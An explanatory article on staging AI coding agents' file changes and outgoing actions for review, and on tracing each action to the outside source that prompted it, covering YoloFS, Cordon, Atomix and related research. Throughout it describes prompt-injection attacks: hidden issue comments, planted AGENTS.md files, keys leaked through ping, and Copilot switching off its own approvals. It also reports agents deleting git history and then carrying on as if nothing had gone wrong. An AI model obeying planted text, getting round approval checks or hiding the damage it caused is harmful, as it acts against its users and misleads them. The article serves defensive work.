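# Holding AI agents' changes for review before they take effect, and tracking which outside source prompted each action

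## What an agent's write is, and how outside text can cause one

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, using each result to choose its next step. The tools let it read files, run commands, edit code and send messages. Much of what it reads comes from people with no authority over the task, such as the author of a web page, an email or a bug report. If one of them includes an instruction there, the agent may follow it using the user's permissions.

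Two defences address this by checking the agent's actions rather than changing the model. One holds the agent's changes in a separate area until a person or a program has checked them. The other records where each piece of data and each instruction came from, so that a checker can trace a change to its source and reject the change if that source was not allowed to cause it.

### The loop and the program around it

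A language model by itself only produces text. A program called the harness turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. It repeats this until the model returns a message with no tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds.

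*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into those that retrieve information and those that change something. The division is useful but imperfect, because a shell command can do both. For example, a command that builds a project reads its source files and also runs any scripts included in the project's dependencies.

We use one example throughout. A software project has a public issue tracker, where anyone with an account can report a problem. Somebody files an issue saying the build fails, and a maintainer tells a coding agent to fix the failure reported in that issue. The agent reads the issue and the build log, edits a few files, and posts a comment saying what it did. But the issue also asks for something the maintainer never requested, a change to the deployment file, which controls where and how releases go out.

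That request may be malicious, or the reporter may honestly believe that the deployment file is part of the problem, and the wording isn't enough to tell which. Either way, a stranger has asked for a change that only the project's maintainers have the right to order.

### One stream of tokens

The agent can have difficulty keeping the maintainer's request apart from the stranger's because both reach the model in the same form. A model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are numbers standing for fragments of text. The harness puts everything into that one sequence, including the standing instructions, the user's message, the issue, the log, and the model's own earlier output.

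The sequence does contain markers of who is speaking. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format, in which a fixed template wraps each message in special tokens, followed by a word for the role, such as "user" or "tool". Ordinary text cannot produce those special tokens. If a web page contains the characters that spell one out, the software converts them into several ordinary tokens. Going back to the last special token and reading the role that follows it is therefore a sound way to identify the speaker.

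Models do not reliably use role tags to identify where text came from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical web text in different role tags so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then put user tags around text written in the style of the model's own reasoning. Despite the tags, the probes registered this text as the model's reasoning, at 85% on average. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

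Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker writes text intended to make the agent act against its user's wishes and plants it in material the agent reads. When the text arrives through a document, a web page or an issue, researchers usually call the attack *indirect* prompt injection.

Edelman and colleagues tested recent models by planting forged user messages, complete with imitation role markers, in the results of tool calls. Because some models refuse a harmful task whoever asks for it, they measured how often each model did the task when the request was forged, as a percentage of how often it did so when the real user asked. In one family of tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test environment for such attacks, this ranged from 63% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 104% for Claude Opus 5, meaning that a forged request worked about as well as a real one on Opus 5. The experimenters gave the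 attacker an advantage by leaving the characters in the forged text unescaped, whereas a careful tool might escape them.

Attacks found in the wild are rarer and cruder. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, for text that the site hides from human readers but agents still receive. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, and 39 of them were in issues. One was in the issue tracker for Google's Gemini CLI. It looked to maintainers like an ordinary bug report about API keys, but its raw text contained a hidden comment with a command for the project's own issue-sorting agent to copy the access token to a place where a later step could leak it.

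When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. I don't find that figure very reassuring, because the census left out attacks in plain sight, and the forgery experiments suggest that the low rate is partly due to how little effort most of these attackers made.

An attacker does not always need to forge anything. Coding agents load certain files in a repository, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, as trusted project guidance. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran agents from four providers in live GitHub workflows and put such a file into a proposed change from an outsider. The workflow checked out the proposal, and the agent reviewing it loaded the outsider's file as instructions from its operator. They tested this and other attacks in configurations that let the agent start without a maintainer's approval,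 and each provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack.

A real case close to the running example involved Cline, an open-source coding tool that used an AI agent to sort the issues filed in its repository. According to adnanthekhan's *Clinejection*, the agent had broad privileges, and from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026 anyone with a GitHub account could exploit it to compromise Cline's production releases.

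### Effects, and the moment they commit

An effect is a lasting or outwardly visible change that a tool call causes. In the example, the edited source files, the posted comment and the altered deployment file are all effects. An agent's "write", in the broad sense, is any such effect.

An effect commits when it becomes durable or visible outside and nobody can withhold it any longer. This definition follows Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), whose runtime for agents, *Cordon*, delays effects until a check has passed. In *Cordon*, a local change commits when it enters the real workspace, and an outgoing action commits when it leaves for a service, a person or a network address. The term comes from databases and differs from a commit in Git, the version-control program, which records a version of some files and which an agent could make in a private copy that nobody else sees.

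With an ordinary coding agent, the call and the commit happen almost together, because the tool changes the file in the project directory as soon as it runs. Some harnesses can undo edits. Claude Code, for example, snapshots each file before editing it so that the user can rewind. But Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that these snapshots cover only file changes, not actions on databases, APIs or deployments. Rewinding also happens after the edit has taken effect, so another program watching the deployment file may already have acted on the new version.

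### Where a check can stop the harm

A check could intervene at five points between the stranger's text and the finished deployment. Chen and colleagues sort existing defences similarly, by the timing of each defence's decision and the evidence used to make it.

| Point | Evidence available | The deployment edit in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model reads | The text and its origin; no action exists yet | The issue asks for a deployment change, among other things |
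| When the model proposes a call | The tool, its arguments and its destination | A request to edit one file in the project |
| While the call runs | The files, processes and addresses the command touches | A write to a path inside the project |
| Just before commit | The finished changes and unsent messages, with the steps behind them if the harness recorded them | A changed release target, a comment not yet posted, and a link back to the issue |
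| After commit | All of that, and the consequences | A release that has gone to the wrong place |

A check at the early points runs before anything has happened, but it has to judge text, or a bare command, by what it might lead to. In the replay by Nakibly and Babo, no attack worked once they had stripped the hidden comments from the text. But stripping them would also disable the markers that some projects use to coordinate their own agents, and it would not stop a request written in visible text. The maintainer cannot withhold the issue from the agent either, because the issue contains the bug report.

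A check on the proposed call has more information to work with, but a command can reveal little about its effects. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a routine build command in a project with a malicious dependency. The approval prompt shows the build command, but not that the dependency's script reads the user's private login key and alters the shell configuration. A sandbox, which confines a running command to certain files and network addresses, would stop the script from reading the key if its rules excluded that file. It would not stop a bad edit to a file that the agent is allowed to change.

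The most evidence about an agent's write is available after it commits, when there is the least power to act on it. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of agents misusing files. In the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were wholly or partly permanent.

Chen and colleagues put the underlying problem formally. Let *H* be the full history of a task: every observation, tool call, result and effect. A given defence *M* works only on some part of that history, its projection π<sub>M</sub>(*H*). Suppose that *H* ends in a forbidden effect and another history *H′* ends in a permitted one, and that

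π<sub>M</sub>(*H*) = π<sub>M</sub>(*H′*).

Then *M* has the same input in both cases and cannot reliably decide which effect should commit. In the running example, the maintainer asked for the deployment change in one history, and text in the issue prompted it in the other. The tool call can be identical in both, so no check that works on the call alone can allow it in the first history and refuse it in the second.

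Checking a write just before commit is not enough by itself. For example, a filter that scans outgoing messages for secrets at that point can miss a secret that the model has summarised or encoded, because it checks only the message and has no record of what went into it.

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each end in a harmful effect and ran imitations of existing defences on them. The imitations stopped the effect before commit in 14 cases, detected it only afterwards in 5, and missed it in 26. The team wrote both the workflows and the imitations, and designed the workflows so that the risk emerges over several steps. The results therefore show that the gap exists, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

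### The argument for deciding just before commit

Evidence accumulates as the task proceeds, and the power to prevent an irreversible effect disappears when it commits. That makes the last moment before commit the natural place to decide. Spelled out, the case rests on five premises:

1. Every effect the agent can cause passes through one point.
2. An effect can wait at that point until a decision arrives.
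3. The person or program that decides has enough information to tell a permitted effect from a forbidden one.
4. The record of which sources led to the effect is correct.
5. What happens in the end is what the decider approved.

If all five hold and the decider judges well, no stranger can cause an effect they had no right to cause. In the example, the build repair takes effect and the deployment edit does not.

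Each premise can fail. Agents may find a way around the checkpoint. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, cut off from the open internet, got out through a shared package service that made requests on their behalf. Some actions are hard to hold for review because the agent needs a real reply before it can take the next step. Reviewers may not understand a command well enough to judge it, or may get so many requests that they approve everything. A record of sources may list every text the model has read without showing which one prompted the action. A file may also change after a reviewer approves a write and before the harness applies it.

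### Reading is already an effect

Holding an agent's writes for review does not, by itself, restrict what it reads. Suppose the issue includes a request to print the project's access token "for diagnosis", and the agent opens the file where the token is stored. This changes nothing in the project, so a reviewer who later inspects the held edits will find nothing wrong with them. But the token is now in the model's context, and discarding the edits won't delete it from there or from anywhere else it is copied. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the harness sends the token there with the next query. The token may also be on disk, since Claude Code, for example, saves every message and tool result to a plain-text log.

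A read can also send data out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code that used planted text to make the agent read a file of API keys and then run `ping`, a command that checks whether another machine responds. The harness required approval for many network commands, but not for this one. `ping` looks up a machine's name before contacting it, and the attacker had arranged for the keys to be part of that name, so the lookup sent the keys to the attacker.

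Zhong and colleagues treat reads differently from writes because an agent that has read a secret cannot unread it. A write can go ahead in a private copy and wait there for review, but the agent needs permission before a sensitive read.

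## Holding file changes apart until they are accepted

Staging a file change means keeping it in a separate area until someone accepts or discards it. The agent must be able to keep working in the meantime. If it edits a source file and then runs the tests, the tests must run on the edited version. A staging system therefore gives the agent a private view of the files, called its shadow state, that includes its uncommitted changes. Other programs on the machine still see the old files.

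In the running example, the agent would repair the source code, make the deployment change requested in the issue and run the build, all in its shadow state. None of this would affect the real project until the maintainer had reviewed it.

### Sandboxes, backups and Git

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, but it does not determine which of the permitted changes are kept. A staging tool holds changes for review but may not restrict what the command can reach. For example, the prototype `try` runs a command and lets the user inspect its effects before applying them, but it allows all network calls, and its README warns that it is not a full sandbox.

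A backup, such as Claude Code's file snapshots, can only undo harm after it happens, and it may be incomplete. According to Claude Code's documentation, rewinding does not undo file changes made by shell commands or by most subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. Missing the shell changes is a large gap, because agents use shell commands for anything from moving a directory to running a build.

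Git keeps a fuller history, but only of the files it tracks in one repository. It leaves out files that the user has told it to ignore, which often include credentials. It also stores the history in an ordinary directory, `.git`, which the agent can damage. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent ran `git reset --hard` and destroyed two days of uncommitted work. In another, an agent deleted a repository's `.git` directory, along with at least 76 commits that existed nowhere else.

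Some coding tools use Git to store their own snapshots outside the project's history. Kiro's *Checkpointing* describes a separate "shadow" repository for each chat session. Nested repositories complicate this, so Roo Code temporarily renames their `.git` directories. Renaming is risky because an interruption at the wrong moment can leave a project without its Git history. One of the collected reports describes this happening with Cline, which used a similar method.

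### How agents damage files

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

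They classed 158 reports as incidents, with confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, in which someone had demonstrated a way to attack. The other 83 were weaknesses, meaning flaws with no demonstrated impact. Among the 207 incidents and exploits, 44% involved writing to files or overwriting them, 39% involved deleting files and 17% involved leaking secrets. Staging could in principle deal with all of these except the leaks.

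Where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 23% of cases ended in total loss, 17% ended in partial loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

Prompt injection played a part in 21 of the 290 reports, while in 130 the model took an action that did not match what the user wanted. So there is a case for staging even without attackers. But the 21 reports are a poor guide to how common attacks are, because people can report only what they notice. In 8% of the reports that covered the user's awareness, the affected user never found out, and security researchers reported the problem instead. Those cases typically involved silent theft of credentials.

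### Earlier systems for provisional changes

Operating-system researchers worked on provisional changes long before coding agents existed. Nightingale, Chen and Flinn (2005) used them for speed in *Speculative Execution in a Distributed File System*. When a program needs an answer from a file server, Speculator, their extension to Linux, saves the program's state, guesses the answer and lets the program continue. If the guess is wrong, Speculator restores the saved state and tries again.

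Until the server replies, Speculator blocks any output to the screen or network that depends on the guess. It also tracks the dependency through files, pipes and signals so that it can roll back other programs that have used a provisional result. A staging system for agents must likewise keep outsiders from acting on a change that may be rejected. It may have to wait hours for a person's decision, whereas a server replies in milliseconds.

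*Operating System Transactions* (Porter, Hofmann and colleagues, 2009) presents TxOS, a version of Linux in which a program can mark the start and end of a group of operations. TxOS hides the results until the group ends, then publishes them all at once. If something fails, TxOS restores the earlier state without disturbing unrelated changes that other programs made in the meantime. Installing the remote-login program OpenSSH this way took only 10% longer.

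TxOS suits an installer better than an agent. A program inside a transaction cannot send a message and wait for the reply, because the system may hold the message until commit, leaving the program waiting forever. Also, if an outside program tries to change a file that the transaction has read or written, TxOS either suspends that program or aborts the transaction. In an agent session left open overnight, such a conflict would either block the user's own work or discard the agent's.

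### The cost of stacking layers

`try` is built on OverlayFS, a component of Linux that can serve as a staging area. Brown explains in *Overlay Filesystem* that it combines two directory trees into one view. The lower tree holds the original files and can stay read-only, while the upper tree collects the changes. When a program opens a lower file for writing, OverlayFS first copies the whole file into the upper tree. When a program deletes a lower file, OverlayFS hides it by putting a marker called a whiteout in the upper tree. The user can discard all the changes by deleting the upper tree.

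Renaming requires a lot of copying because the upper tree has to mirror the layout of the lower one. To rename a large file, OverlayFS copies its unchanged contents to the upper tree under the new name and leaves a whiteout at the old one. If a program tries to rename a directory from the lower tree, OverlayFS by default returns the error for a move between two disks, and the standard `mv` command responds by copying the entire directory. An optional feature avoids this copying for directories, but not for single files.

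Undoing one command is also awkward, because a single upper tree combines all the agent's changes without separating them by command. To keep a restore point after each command, the system has to freeze the current layer and put a new one on top, and looking up a file may then require searching the whole stack. *DeltaBox* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) stacks OverlayFS layers dynamically to provide checkpoints within milliseconds. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses a similar chain in BranchFS, a filesystem for agents that try several solutions in parallel and keep one.

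### How YoloFS stores a change

YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues presented at the operating-systems conference SOSP in 2026, avoids these costs by storing the contents of files separately from their names. It sits between the agent's commands and the ordinary filesystem, and it covers the whole machine rather than just the project. It has three main parts:

- The *flat file store* is a plain directory that holds every changed or new file under a number.
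- The *override tree* is a map in memory. It links a path to a numbered file in the store, to some location in the original filesystem, or to nothing, which means that the file no longer exists. A path with no entry leads to the original file as usual.
- The *session journal* is a list of every change to the override tree, to which YoloFS only ever adds.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the design with six system calls, which are requests from a program to the operating system. The original directory `a` contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`.

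| System call | Change to the override tree | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open `a/x` and empty it | `a/x` leads to staged file 1, which is empty | `a/x` (empty), `a/y`, `a/z` |
| 2. Write to the open file | None, and no journal entry; the text goes into staged file 1 | `a/x` (new text), `a/y`, `a/z` |
| 3. Delete `a/y` | `a/y` leads to nothing | `a/x` (new text), `a/z` |
| 4. Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` leads to staged file 1, and `a/x` to nothing | `a/y` (new text), `a/z` |
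| 5. Create the directory `c` | `c` leads to staged item 2, an empty directory | `a/y` (new text), `a/z`, `c` |
| 6. Rename `a` to `c/b` | `c/b` leads to the original `a`, and `a` to nothing; the entries for `x` and `y` move along | `c/b/y` (new text), `c/b/z` |

The final merged view contains `y` and `z` inside `c/b`. To open `c/b/z`, YoloFS finds that `c/b` leads to the original `a` and opens the original `a/z`, without having copied it. The real directory `a` still holds its three files, unchanged.

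A separate command-line program replays the journal for the review and works out the net result: `a` has become `c/b`, `x` is gone and `y` has changed. Renames therefore require almost no work, whatever the size of the file. Editing part of an existing file still requires a full copy, as it does in OverlayFS.

### Going back, asking and committing

By default, YoloFS adds a marker to the journal after each command. The entries between two consecutive markers record one command's changes, and the agent receives a summary of them. If the agent later writes to a file that it staged before the latest marker, YoloFS puts the new version in a fresh copy and keeps the old one. YoloFS still uses only one override tree, so opening a file does not get slower as snapshots accumulate.

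An agent that finds a mistake can "travel" back to an earlier snapshot. The command-line program replays the journal entries that lead to that point, rebuilds the override tree and passes it to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The abandoned entries stay in the journal. Conventional rollback, in filesystems such as ZFS, discards everything after the restored snapshot, and YoloFS's *Design and implementation* argues that this erases the evidence of the mistake. In the running example, if the agent made the deployment edit and then reversed it, the final changes would show no trace of the edit, but the journal would record both steps.

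YoloFS controls sensitive reads with rules attached to paths. A rule can allow access, deny it, permit reading only, ask the user every time, or ask only before a write. The nearest rule above a file in the directory tree applies. When a rule requires asking, YoloFS pauses the process and shows the user the path, operation and process name. The user can save the answer as a lasting rule. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. The journal also records denied attempts, so they appear in the review.

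Only the user can commit changes. The kernel recognises the agent's processes because they run with YoloFS as their root filesystem, and it rejects their attempts to commit changes or alter the rules. When the user commits, the command-line program goes through the override tree, puts each staged file in its real location, and applies the agent's renames and deletions.

Zhong and colleagues describe three choices: committing the session, aborting it or leaving it staged. A maintainer who wants the build repair but not the deployment edit would therefore have to get that edit reversed in the shadow state before committing, for instance by telling the agent to restore the old file.

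### What the tests found

Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent notices damage when it gets a list of changed files. They wrote 11 tiny projects in which a routine command does something destructive, such as a formatter that deletes documentation. In some, the damage is easy to foresee from reading a short script. In others, it comes from a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did each task with and without YoloFS and got no hint to look for damage.

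Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the remaining one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of them. In one of these, a packaging command deleted the source code. The agent reversed the deletion at once, then traced the cause through three levels of scripts.

In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source directory and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. An installation script replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and a repair tool altered two configuration files. All these changes were still in the staging area, where a user could have rejected them.

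YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* counts the three as caught, for a score of 11 out of 11, although no person reviewed anything in the experiment. Codex gets zero, even though it asked the user in every task before running the command outside its sandbox. The two do differ in what they show the user, since Codex's prompt contains only the command and YoloFS shows the damage. But the score of 11 assumes that a user would spot what the agent had missed.

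These three failures are also the closest to the running example. An agent that has followed a stranger's request to edit the deployment file will see nothing unexpected when that edit appears in its summary. None of the 11 tasks included planted instructions, so the results are good evidence that agents can catch side effects they did not intend, but they do not show what happens when an attacker has changed what the agent is trying to do.

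Another 112 tasks measured how often each harness interrupts the user. Each task was a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file, on a path inside the project, outside it or behind a symbolic link.

| Setup | Success rate | User interactions per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
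| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions in Claude Code and matched Codex. It never interrupted the user for work inside the project. However, the count includes only times when the agent has to stop and wait for the user. It excludes the final review, where staging moves much of the checking, and the experiment did not measure how long that review takes.

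YoloFS slowed file operations only slightly. It read and wrote a large staged file at within 2% of the speed of ext4, the ordinary Linux filesystem underneath. OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots because its list of layers exceeded a kernel limit, while YoloFS handled hundreds without slowing down. In a realistic session of work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS was about as fast as ext4 until the end, when committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS on the same work.

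### A file that does harm later

Suppose the agent plants a harmful line in a script that the build runs. If the agent runs the build before the commit, the script runs inside the shadow state, where YoloFS stages its file changes. If the script tries to read the user's private login key, that triggers a permission request. But YoloFS protects only files, so the script could still send the project's source code to a stranger over the network. Preventing that requires a sandbox or an outbox, a list that holds outgoing actions until someone approves them.

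After the commit, the script is an ordinary file. The next time the maintainer builds the project, the script runs with the maintainer's full permissions, and nothing holds its effects for review. Zhong and colleagues' example of a review screen likewise includes a script being renamed to `~/.bashrc`, a file that the user's shell runs when it starts. The screen shows the rename, but the harm would begin only when the user next opened a terminal.

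The collected reports contain real examples of delayed harm. One agent changed a user's script so that it automatically deleted 50 voice samples, hand-picked over seven sessions. Security researchers hid test files in a package of agent skills, knowing that common test programs would find and run them automatically. Planted text got GitHub's Copilot to edit a settings file and switch off its own approval prompts. Staging would delay this attack if the harness read its settings from outside the shadow state, but the attack would still take effect if someone carelessly committed the edit.

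Running the build and the tests before the commit reveals some of the later effects among the staged changes. It can miss others, because a script can check the date, or whether it is running in a staging area, and do nothing harmful until the commit. It also cannot show what the deployment file in the running example will do. That file takes effect on a release service outside the shadow state, so the maintainer can judge the edit only by reading it.

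### A file that the user edits meanwhile

The other hard case can arise without an attacker. Suppose the agent starts editing the project's `Makefile`, which contains the build instructions, and YoloFS copies the file into its store. The maintainer then corrects a line in the original file with an ordinary editor. The agent does not see the correction because it is working on the staged copy. When the maintainer commits the session, YoloFS replaces the original with the staged copy, and the correction is lost.

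Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other systems, and they describe no check at commit for changes to the original. The review gives some protection because it compares the staged files with the originals as they are at that moment, so the maintainer's correction would appear as a line that the commit would remove. But the maintainer would have to notice this among the agent's other changes, and a correction made after the review would not appear in it.

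Other systems avoid the problem by restricting changes to the original files. Wang and Zheng make these files read-only while any agent branch exists. This prevents conflicts, but the maintainer cannot save anything until the agent has finished. If several branches are open, the first commit also invalidates the rest, even those that changed different files. Brown's documentation for OverlayFS forbids changes to the lower tree while the overlay is in use and leaves the result undefined if someone makes them.

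Restoring a backup can be worse than any of these because, as Porter and colleagues point out, returning a whole disk to an earlier checkpoint also erases unrelated work done since.

A more practical remedy is to record which version of each file the agent started from and compare it with the current one at commit. If they match, the system can commit the staged file. If they differ, the system can stop, or it can merge the two sets of changes as Git does and ask the user about any lines that both sides changed. Even a merge without such conflicts can be wrong. The maintainer might rename a build step at the top of the `Makefile` while the agent adds a call to the old name at the bottom. The merged file needs its own test and review because the agent never built it and the maintainer never read it.

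## Holding messages and other irreversible actions until commit

A staging area works for files because they stay on a machine that the user controls. But once the harness posts the agent's comment on the issue, people can read it and other programs can respond to it, and discarding the agent's shadow state won't take it back. To hold such an action for review, the harness has to record it in an outbox and carry it out only at commit.

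### What a system can take back

A system can roll back some effects completely. If it discards a staged edit, the project is exactly as it was. For other effects, it can only compensate, which means taking another action to make up for the first. For example, a shop can refund a payment, and a maintainer can post a correction under a wrong comment.

Compensation need not restore the state that would have existed without the mistake, as Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) explain in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*. Their example is a customer who returns goods. By then the shop may have ordered replacements and added the customer to a mailing list, and it must decide what to do about each.

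Nothing can roll back a leaked key or properly compensate for it. The maintainer can delete the comment that contains the key and replace the key to prevent further use, but anyone who has already used the old key keeps whatever they got with it.

Database designers dealt with similar problems decades ago. A *write-ahead log* records each change in durable storage before the system makes it, so that after a crash the system can undo unfinished work and redo finished work. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) adds a rule for irreversible actions, such as dispensing cash. The system logs the action, performs it only after the transaction commits, and numbers it so that repeating it after a crash has no effect. *Two-phase commit* coordinates a transaction across several systems. A coordinator asks each system whether it is ready to commit, and a system that replies yes can no longer back out.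 The coordinator announces the commit only if every system replies yes. A *saga*, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987, splits a long job into short transactions that commit one at a time, each with a compensating action to run if a later transaction fails.

Two-phase commit would suit agents well if outside services supported it. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues do not expect this soon, because a service would have to keep data locked while it waited for the others (*Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, 2025). So if a task ends with an email and a comment, the harness has to send one before the other, and the second can fail after the first has been sent.

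### Acting first and undoing later

An early proposal was to let agents act immediately and have people check the results. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge an outcome than the code that would produce it. Their runtime, also called GoEX, undoes unwanted actions where it can and limits the damage where it can't.

To undo a call to an outside service, GoEX looks up the reverse call in a table. If the table has no entry, GoEX prompts the language model to write one, then records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to those calls. For databases, GoEX can either run a reverse operation or keep the transaction open until the user accepts it, which is effectively holding the change.

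Whether GoEX can undo an action also depends on preparation. For example, it could restore a deleted email if it had saved a copy beforehand. But Patil and colleagues concede that it can't really unsend an email, so in that case they limit the agent's access instead. GoEX searches the user's prompt for the name of a service and supplies credentials only for that service. A request to send a Slack message gives the agent access to Slack but not to the user's bank.

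This would do little for the maintainer in the running example, for whom even one leaked key is too many. The agent needs access to the issue tracker to post its comment, and it could use the same access to post a key there.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) compared acting immediately with holding actions until commit. It gave each of several methods 500 chances to send an email that the method should withhold because a tool had failed, a time limit had passed, the agent had relied on outdated data, a parallel attempt had won, or a check had vetoed the task.

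| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Saga: send, then compensate | 400 |
| Restore the agent's saved state and repeat the steps | 200 |
| Atomix: hold until commit | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails it was supposed to send. Two other methods that held the email until commit also leaked nothing, so holding the email prevented the leaks, rather than anything specific to Atomix. The last row shows how much depends on someone classifying each tool correctly.

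Atomix holds only some actions until commit. It runs reversible ones immediately, including some file edits and database writes, and compensates for them if the task fails. This is reasonable for a refundable hotel booking but would be dangerous for the deployment file, since a release service could act on the new version before Atomix restored the old one.

### Cordon's transaction

Cordon, the runtime introduced earlier, holds local changes and outgoing actions together until it can judge the whole task. Chen and colleagues call the unit of judgement a semantic transaction and define it as a tuple:

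*T* = ⟨scope, intents, *R*, *W*, *D*, *E*, *O*, *G*, *A*, status⟩.

| Field | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| scope | The task whose effects Cordon judges together | Fixing the reported build failure |
| intents | The operations the agent has requested | Reads, edits, a build and a comment |
| *R* | The sources the agent has read | The issue, the build log and the source files |
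| *W*, *D* | Local writes and deletions that Cordon can still discard | The source repair and the deployment edit |
| *E* | External effects waiting in the outbox | The unsent comment |
| *O* | Results that tools returned or that the agent derived from them | The text of the issue, a summary of the log |
| *G* | The lineage graph, which records what influenced what | A link from the issue to the deployment edit |
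| *A* | Delegated authority and the approvals still required | Permission to repair the source code |
| status | Active, validating, committed, aborted or compensated | Active while the agent works |

A transaction can last for many turns of the agent loop. It ends when the user sets a new task or changes what the agent is authorized to do.

Links in the lineage graph are *typed* by what they connect. A link from *R* to *O* records that information entered the task. A link within *O* records a transformation, such as summarising or decoding. A link from *O* to *W* or *D* records that a result led to a local change, and a link from *O* to *E* records that a result influenced the content, destination or authorisation of an outgoing action.

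Cordon builds this graph as the task runs. It gives each tool result an identifier and adds a link when a later operation uses that result. It does not rely on the model's own account of its reasons. The graph is only as good as the links Cordon records. Links that pass through the model are the hardest to get right, because the model may draw on everything it has read.

### Preparing, validating and committing

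In the *prepare* phase, Cordon applies local changes to the agent's shadow state and puts outgoing actions in the outbox. Each outbox entry has six fields:

- the sink, such as a Slack channel
- a reference to the content
- a reference to the lineage of that content
- the state of its authorisation
- an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same if Cordon has to retry the action
- the release status, such as pending or released

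In the *validate* phase, Cordon judges the lineage, the authority and the waiting effects together. It does so against the constraints at that time, *C*<sub>t</sub> = (*I*<sub>t</sub>, *A*<sub>t</sub>, *P*<sub>t</sub>), which are the user's current intent, the authority granted to the agent and the system's policy. Cordon may commit only under this condition:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*<sub>t</sub>) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

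Cordon commits a transaction only if it satisfies the constraints, its external effects are still unsent, and Cordon can still restore the local files. To commit, Cordon moves the local changes into the real workspace and releases the approved outgoing actions. If validation fails, it discards the changes, cancels the actions and keeps a record. Actions that need a person's approval wait in the outbox.

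Most of the difficulty is in the word "valid". Chen and colleagues spell it out in nine invariants, conditions that every transaction must meet, in three groups:

- *Flow (two invariants).* No path in the lineage graph may lead from a secret to an external sink without authorisation. The graph must follow information through every transformation that preserves its influence.
- *Commit (four invariants).* Untrusted input may not justify a sensitive local change unless the current constraints allow it. External effects must stay in the outbox until validation succeeds and the transaction commits. An abort, refusal, timeout or rollback must restore every recoverable file. Every operation with side effects must appear in the transaction before commit, or else Cordon must record a violation.
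- *Authority (three invariants).* The agent's authority must stay within the task's purpose, resources, destinations, capabilities and time. A person's approval must apply to one transaction object, one action, one sink and one period. Decisions, approvals, violations and recovery steps must leave durable records.

In the running example, the rule about untrusted input should stop the deployment edit. Cordon can apply that rule only if the issue is marked as untrusted, the deployment file is marked as sensitive, and the edit is traced to the issue. If any of this information is missing, the edit looks like part of the repair.

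### A log, a summary and a Slack message

To illustrate the case for judging the whole task, Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a service outage. The agent reads the application's logs, one of which contains an API key. It runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a Slack message for the on-call team.

Each call would seem justified if checked separately. The agent can't diagnose the outage without the logs, summarising them is routine, and the team expects a message. A scan of the finished message could also miss the key if a command had encoded it. The problem is the path from log to summary to message, so Cordon records that the log contains a secret, that the summary came from the log, and that the message uses the summary. If the Slack channel isn't authorised to receive anything derived from that secret, Cordon cancels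 the message.

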